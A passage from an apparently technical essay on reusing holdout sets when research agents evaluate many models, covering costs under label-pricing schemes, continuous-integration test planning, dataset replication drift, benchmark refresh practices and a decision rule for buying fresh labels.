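A user whose queries don't depend on any earlier answers is unlikely to cause an early halt. With high probability, such a user pays at most

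(96/τ²)·(1 + ln M)

labels for M queries, so the average price falls quickly. For users who adapt, Woodworth and colleagues define an autonomous user as any set of queries that depend only on answers within the same set. The total cost to such a user grows roughly as √M. Nine research agents with a common forum count as one autonomous user if they ignore everyone else's results. If they also read another team's results, the two teams' queries have to count together.

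The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The accuracy guarantee covers all queries together, so, unlike with the Ladder, an agent gains nothing by opening more accounts. A rich user can't buy an inflated score either, because the high fee pays for new data that correct the score.

Both growth rates are close to the best possible, but the fee for a single query can be very large, and it may be charged to an agent whose query was only the last of many that overfit. Woodworth and colleagues describe an alternative based on Thresholdout that limits the price of each query. In exchange, users who do not adapt pay an amount that grows as a higher power of log M.

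### What the constants show

The two starting samples contain about 73,000 examples, which would cost $7,300 at 10 cents each. If the scheme had to be accurate to within 1 point instead of 5, it would start with 1.8 million examples.

The price guarantees are much weaker than the growth rates suggest. A user with 1,000 queries chosen in advance could pay up to 304,000 labels, although 2,100 examples are enough to score 1,000 such models to within 5 points. For an autonomous user, the proof rules out an early halt, with high probability, only if the number of queries in the round satisfies

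M ≤ n²τ⁴ / (175,760·ln²(8n²/β))

where n is the size of each sample. At an accuracy of 5 points, the right-hand side stays below 1 until each sample has about 6.1 million examples. The proof therefore doesn't cover even one adaptive query in the first five rounds. If all five ended early, users would have to pay for 26.5 million labels, or $2.65 million at 10 cents each.

These numbers concern only the price. The answers are accurate to within 5 points from the first query, whether or not a round ends early. Woodworth and colleagues call the constants pessimistic, and a rough calculation for the first round supports this. The boosting attack would need about 650 queries, more than the round allows, to push the scores on S and T 2.5 points apart. A stronger version that weights every list by its score would need about 200. For an ordinary model with 90% accuracy, chance differences between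 the two scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

A research agent that overfits as little as those in the published experiments would therefore probably get all 569 answers from the first 73,000 examples. Collecting a fresh sample for each query would take about 1.1 million examples. An operator running a single search could use only the first round and skip the fees, since there would be no next sample to pay for.

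Woodworth and colleagues ran no experiments on what typical users would pay, because there was no accepted model of a slightly adaptive user. The query logs of research agents could now provide one.

The scheme also discards its old samples when it buys new ones. In *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, Neil Marchant and Benjamin Rubinstein proved the first guarantees for keeping the old examples and adding new ones. The agent may decide how many queries to make as the data arrive, and for a fixed rate of growth, the data required still grow with the square root of the number of queries. But the guarantee weakens the more the dataset grows during the search, and it assumes that new and old examples come from the same distribution.

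### Planning labels for a series of releases

Two systems from researchers at ETH Zurich and their collaborators use these counting arguments to schedule the collection of test data. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, adapted the standard software engineering practice of automatically testing every change to a program. The operator specifies a condition, such as "at least 80% accurate, give or take 5 points", and the number of releases to test. The system calculates how many labels are needed, tells developers whether each release passed, and raises an alarm when it needs a new test set. Developers may then use the old set freely.

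The number of labels depends on what developers learn. The table is for 32 releases and a 99.99% chance that all the tests are valid.

| Feedback to developers | Possible histories | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Pass or fail after each release | 2³² | 6,279 | 156,956 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set after each pass | 32 per test set | 2,536 per test set | 63,381 per test set |

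Replacing the test set after each pass keeps the count low because every earlier answer on the current set must have been "fail". Renggli and colleagues recommend this for conditions that releases rarely meet, such as a gain of 10 points. Reusing one set takes fewer examples when a research agent finds improvements frequently. Seven sets, each replaced at the next improvement, would need about 15,000 examples in total to match the 4.7-point guarantee that one reused set of 5,000 gives with one-bit answers.

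Comparing two releases takes more labels than testing one against a fixed threshold. For ±1 point with pass-or-fail feedback, the basic formula gives about 642,000 labels. If successive models give different predictions on at most 10% of examples, a tighter inequality reduces this to 67,000. The operator also needs labels only for the examples where the predictions differ, since the models are both right or both wrong on the rest. Renggli and colleagues put this at 2,188 labels per release, or three hours of work at five seconds each, but that figure leaves out the correction for repeated tests. With the correction for 32 releases, the same formula gives about 6,800 labels, or more than nine hours, though some examples may already have labels from earlier releases.

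Hubis and colleagues' system, ease.ml/meter, suits an agent with a rich development set. Developers can study every error on that set, while the system uses a hidden test set to measure how far scores on the development set have drifted from scores on unseen examples. The system reports only which of, say, five ranges the drift falls into, without revealing the test score. Developers replace the development set when the drift becomes too large.

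For ten models, an error of 1 point and a 1% chance of failure, a fresh test set for each model would take 380,000 labels, while the meter takes 108,000. A simpler version of the meter reports only the worst drift so far. Its reading can rise at most four times, which allows far fewer possible sequences of readings. By its formula, about 6,000 hidden examples would be enough to monitor 500 models to within 5 points with 95% probability, compared with 162,000 for the full meter. The operator would learn when the development data had become misleading, but not which model caused it.

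### When new examples differ from the old

All these calculations assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which is hard to arrange even for photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the network ResNet-152, for example, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%.

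Such a drop can come from chance in sampling, from years of adaptation to the old images, or from new images that are harder. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so chance accounts for at most about one percentage point. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, since their developers had seen the most earlier scores. Instead, each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation had inflated all scores equally.

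They did show how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They measured how many crowdworkers agreed that each candidate image belonged to its class, then built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set that best matched the original's level of agreement, but 2.1 points higher for the set with the highest agreement.

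Even the careful matching was biased, because an image that looks easy in a noisy measurement is often harder than it seems. The best of many noisy model scores often overstates that model's quality in a similar way. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the agreement again and corrected for errors in the first measurement. They estimate that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

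An operator who replaces a holdout mid-search must therefore rescore the current best model on the new examples. Otherwise, an agent working on ImageNet could see an apparent drop of 11 points and reject every real improvement. Rescoring needs no extra labels. A more reliable approach is to collect one large pool at the start, split it at random and keep some parts unused. If labels are expensive, the operator can store those parts unlabelled and pay for labels only when the search reaches them, as long as the labelling procedure stays the same.

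Benchmarks for language models now regularly face the same problem. *Position* (2026) reports that LiveBench, which draws on recent mathematics contests, papers and news, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set changes roughly every six months. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends using a fixed group of questions to track changes between models, and reporting results on new questions separately because they may differ in difficulty.

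*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in obscure languages, commits to creating at least 40 new private problems every six months and rerunning all earlier models. It publishes overall accuracy but never results for individual private problems. However, a score on 40 problems alone has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 21 points. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, plans only yearly updates because suitable new facts are scarce and generating questions is expensive.

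Unlike rationing, fresh questions also prevent a language model from relying on memorised answers. This advantage is temporary if the questions are public, because they soon enter the training data of later models (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026).

### Choosing between new labels and rationed scores

The choice depends on the price of a label, the number of queries and the gain the operator expects from an experiment. Expected gains come first, because they determine how many examples a useful comparison takes. If exactly one of two models is right on a share d of the examples, a true gain of g is at least twice the standard deviation of the measured difference when

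n ≥ 4d/g²

With d at 4%, detecting a 1-point gain takes 1,600 examples, and detecting a 0.2-point gain takes 40,000. An operator who cannot collect enough examples should have the agent try larger changes or stop, since neither full scores nor one-bit answers will reliably identify such small gains.

If the operator can afford enough examples, the rest of the decision is as follows:

1. **Buy a fresh sample for every query** if the additional labels cost less than the experiments that rationed answers would waste. This is most likely for new text and automatically checked answers.
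2. **Seal a small test set and show full scores on the rest** if only the final model needs a guarantee. This is usually the best choice when examples are expensive.
3. **Reuse one holdout with one-bit answers** if the operator needs guarantees during the search and typical gains are several times the noise. Buy a new holdout when the improvement budget runs out, if further gains are worth its price.

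The operator can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop buying. In the example with 50 queries, a fresh sample has about 1,720 examples and costs $172 at 10 cents each. If one experiment in ten gains 1 point, the expected gain is 0.1 points per experiment. Each point must then be worth at least $1,720 to cover the labels alone. With research-level problems at $600 each, each point would have to be worth more than $10 million.
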